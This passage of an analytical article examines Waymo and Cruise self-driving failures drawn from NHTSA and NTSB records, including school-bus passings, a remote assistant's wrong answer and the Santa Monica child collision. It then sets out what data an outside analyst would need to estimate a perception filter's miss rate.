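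The fix evidently did not stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, but it may have reduced the number of incidents. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it was much longer. If the cars had passed eight stopped buses a month for two months before the fix and two a month for the next twelve, 24 of the 40 incidents, or 60 per cent, would have happened after the fix, even though the monthly number fell by three quarters. To compare the two periods, an analyst would need the number of incidents in each and the number of stopped buses the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

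Some of the later incidents may also have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed it, and there was no crash.

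The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the NTSB did, since the agency's preliminary account gave no probable cause. The assistant's answer was wrong, but Waymo's design let a single wrong answer cancel a correct stop. The NTSB has not reported what the assistant could see, how confident the software was about the signals, or whether strong evidence from the car's own sensors could have overruled the answer.

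The car had stopped for a possible hazard, so counting this incident as a failure of its perception would be misleading. The assistant in effect acted as a false-alarm filter by telling the car that the hazard was not real. A better detector might have made the question unnecessary, but only a change in how the car uses remote answers would protect it from another wrong answer.

### The collision in Santa Monica

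A car can also hit someone when no filter has failed. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

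The braking suggests the system detected the girl before the impact, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not give the time of detection. A car that travels at 17 mph, responds after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop. If she came into view less than 8 metres ahead, such a car would have hit her even if its filters had worked perfectly. At 10 mph, the same car would have needed less than 4 metres to stop.

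NHTSA is examining how cautiously the car drove as well as how it reacted. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026) on the collision, the agency is considering whether the car drove carefully enough for a place near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. A filter cannot discard a child the sensors cannot yet detect, but software can fail to use signs that a child may appear. Neither agency has reported whether Waymo's software used such signs.

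The two agencies also describe the girl's movements differently. NHTSA wrote in January that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later wrote, based on video, that she had gotten out of a car in the queue. Her starting point affects how early the sensors could have detected her.

### What the companies leave out

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in its reports on poles and on gates, as did Cruise in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, on the articulated bus. Waymo left the field blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. The public's knowledge of the causes comes from the defect descriptions and chronologies, which the companies also wrote. The companies know their own software best, but they also have an interest in how the public sees a failure. In the school-bus report,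 for instance, Waymo added that the sensors for detecting vulnerable road users "remained fully functional".

NHTSA can demand a fuller count of failures than the citations give. In its school-bus inquiry, it asked Waymo about every known allegation that a car had passed a bus while the stop arm was out, or while the bus was preparing to load or unload passengers. A count of citations would miss the first incident that Waymo traced to the faulty release, because the car passed the bus without receiving one.

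A failure also has to leave a trace before anyone can report it. School buses in Austin carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm, so the school district could document violations that harmed nobody. No similar cameras record cars that fail to notice a chain. If a car overlooks one and turns off before reaching it, the error may remain in the company's logs, but it will not appear in a recall report.

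Recall and defect files, like crash investigations, do not record how often a filter worked, but needless braking sometimes leads to a recall. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly, which may increase the risk of a rear-end collision, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*. The latter lists an erroneous response to a perceived risk ahead as one cause. The recall confirms that false alarms can also be a safety defect, but it gives no basis for comparing their harm with that of missed objects.

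Cruise once estimated how often a defect would cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her forward as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct their collision-detection software. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports that the company estimated a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. This estimate spans a factor of ten, and it doesn't give the software's error rate because it combines the chance of such an accident with the chance that the software mishandles it.

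### The data needed to estimate a miss rate

A filter's miss rate is the share of relevant inputs that it drops. The recall files include neither the number dropped nor the total number of relevant inputs. Even for school buses, where outsiders documented many incidents, the number of encounters is missing. The 12 citations Waymo's cars received would represent 1.2 per cent of encounters if the cars met 1,000 stopped school buses in that period, and 0.012 per cent if they met 100,000. Neither figure would be the filter's miss rate, because the cars had detected the buses.

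To calculate a miss rate, an outside analyst would need:

- a random sample of all drives, including those in which nothing went wrong
- a definition of a relevant input that the company fixed before examining the results, such as any object inside a worst-case safety zone
- an independent record of what was on the road, from human labellers or from slower software that processes every sensor reading
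- logs of each object's detection, confidence, class and scores, and of every step that removed it or delayed a response
- the duration of each miss, the car's speed, the lighting and the software version.

Measuring a filter's miss rate requires checking the objects it kept as well as those it dropped. Suppose a filter drops a million objects, of which 100 were relevant, and keeps 900 other relevant ones. Only 0.01 per cent of the dropped objects were relevant, but the filter missed 100 of the 1,000 relevant objects, a miss rate of 10 per cent.

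The same logs could show how often a suppressed response would have been a false alarm, which a company needs to know to justify the suppression.

School buses would be a practical place to start, because their cameras already record vehicles that illegally pass the stop arm. If they also recorded the Waymo cars that stayed stopped, a school district could calculate the cars' failure rate without the company's data. It would still need Waymo's logs to find out whether the software had failed to detect the bus, applied the wrong rule or followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant.
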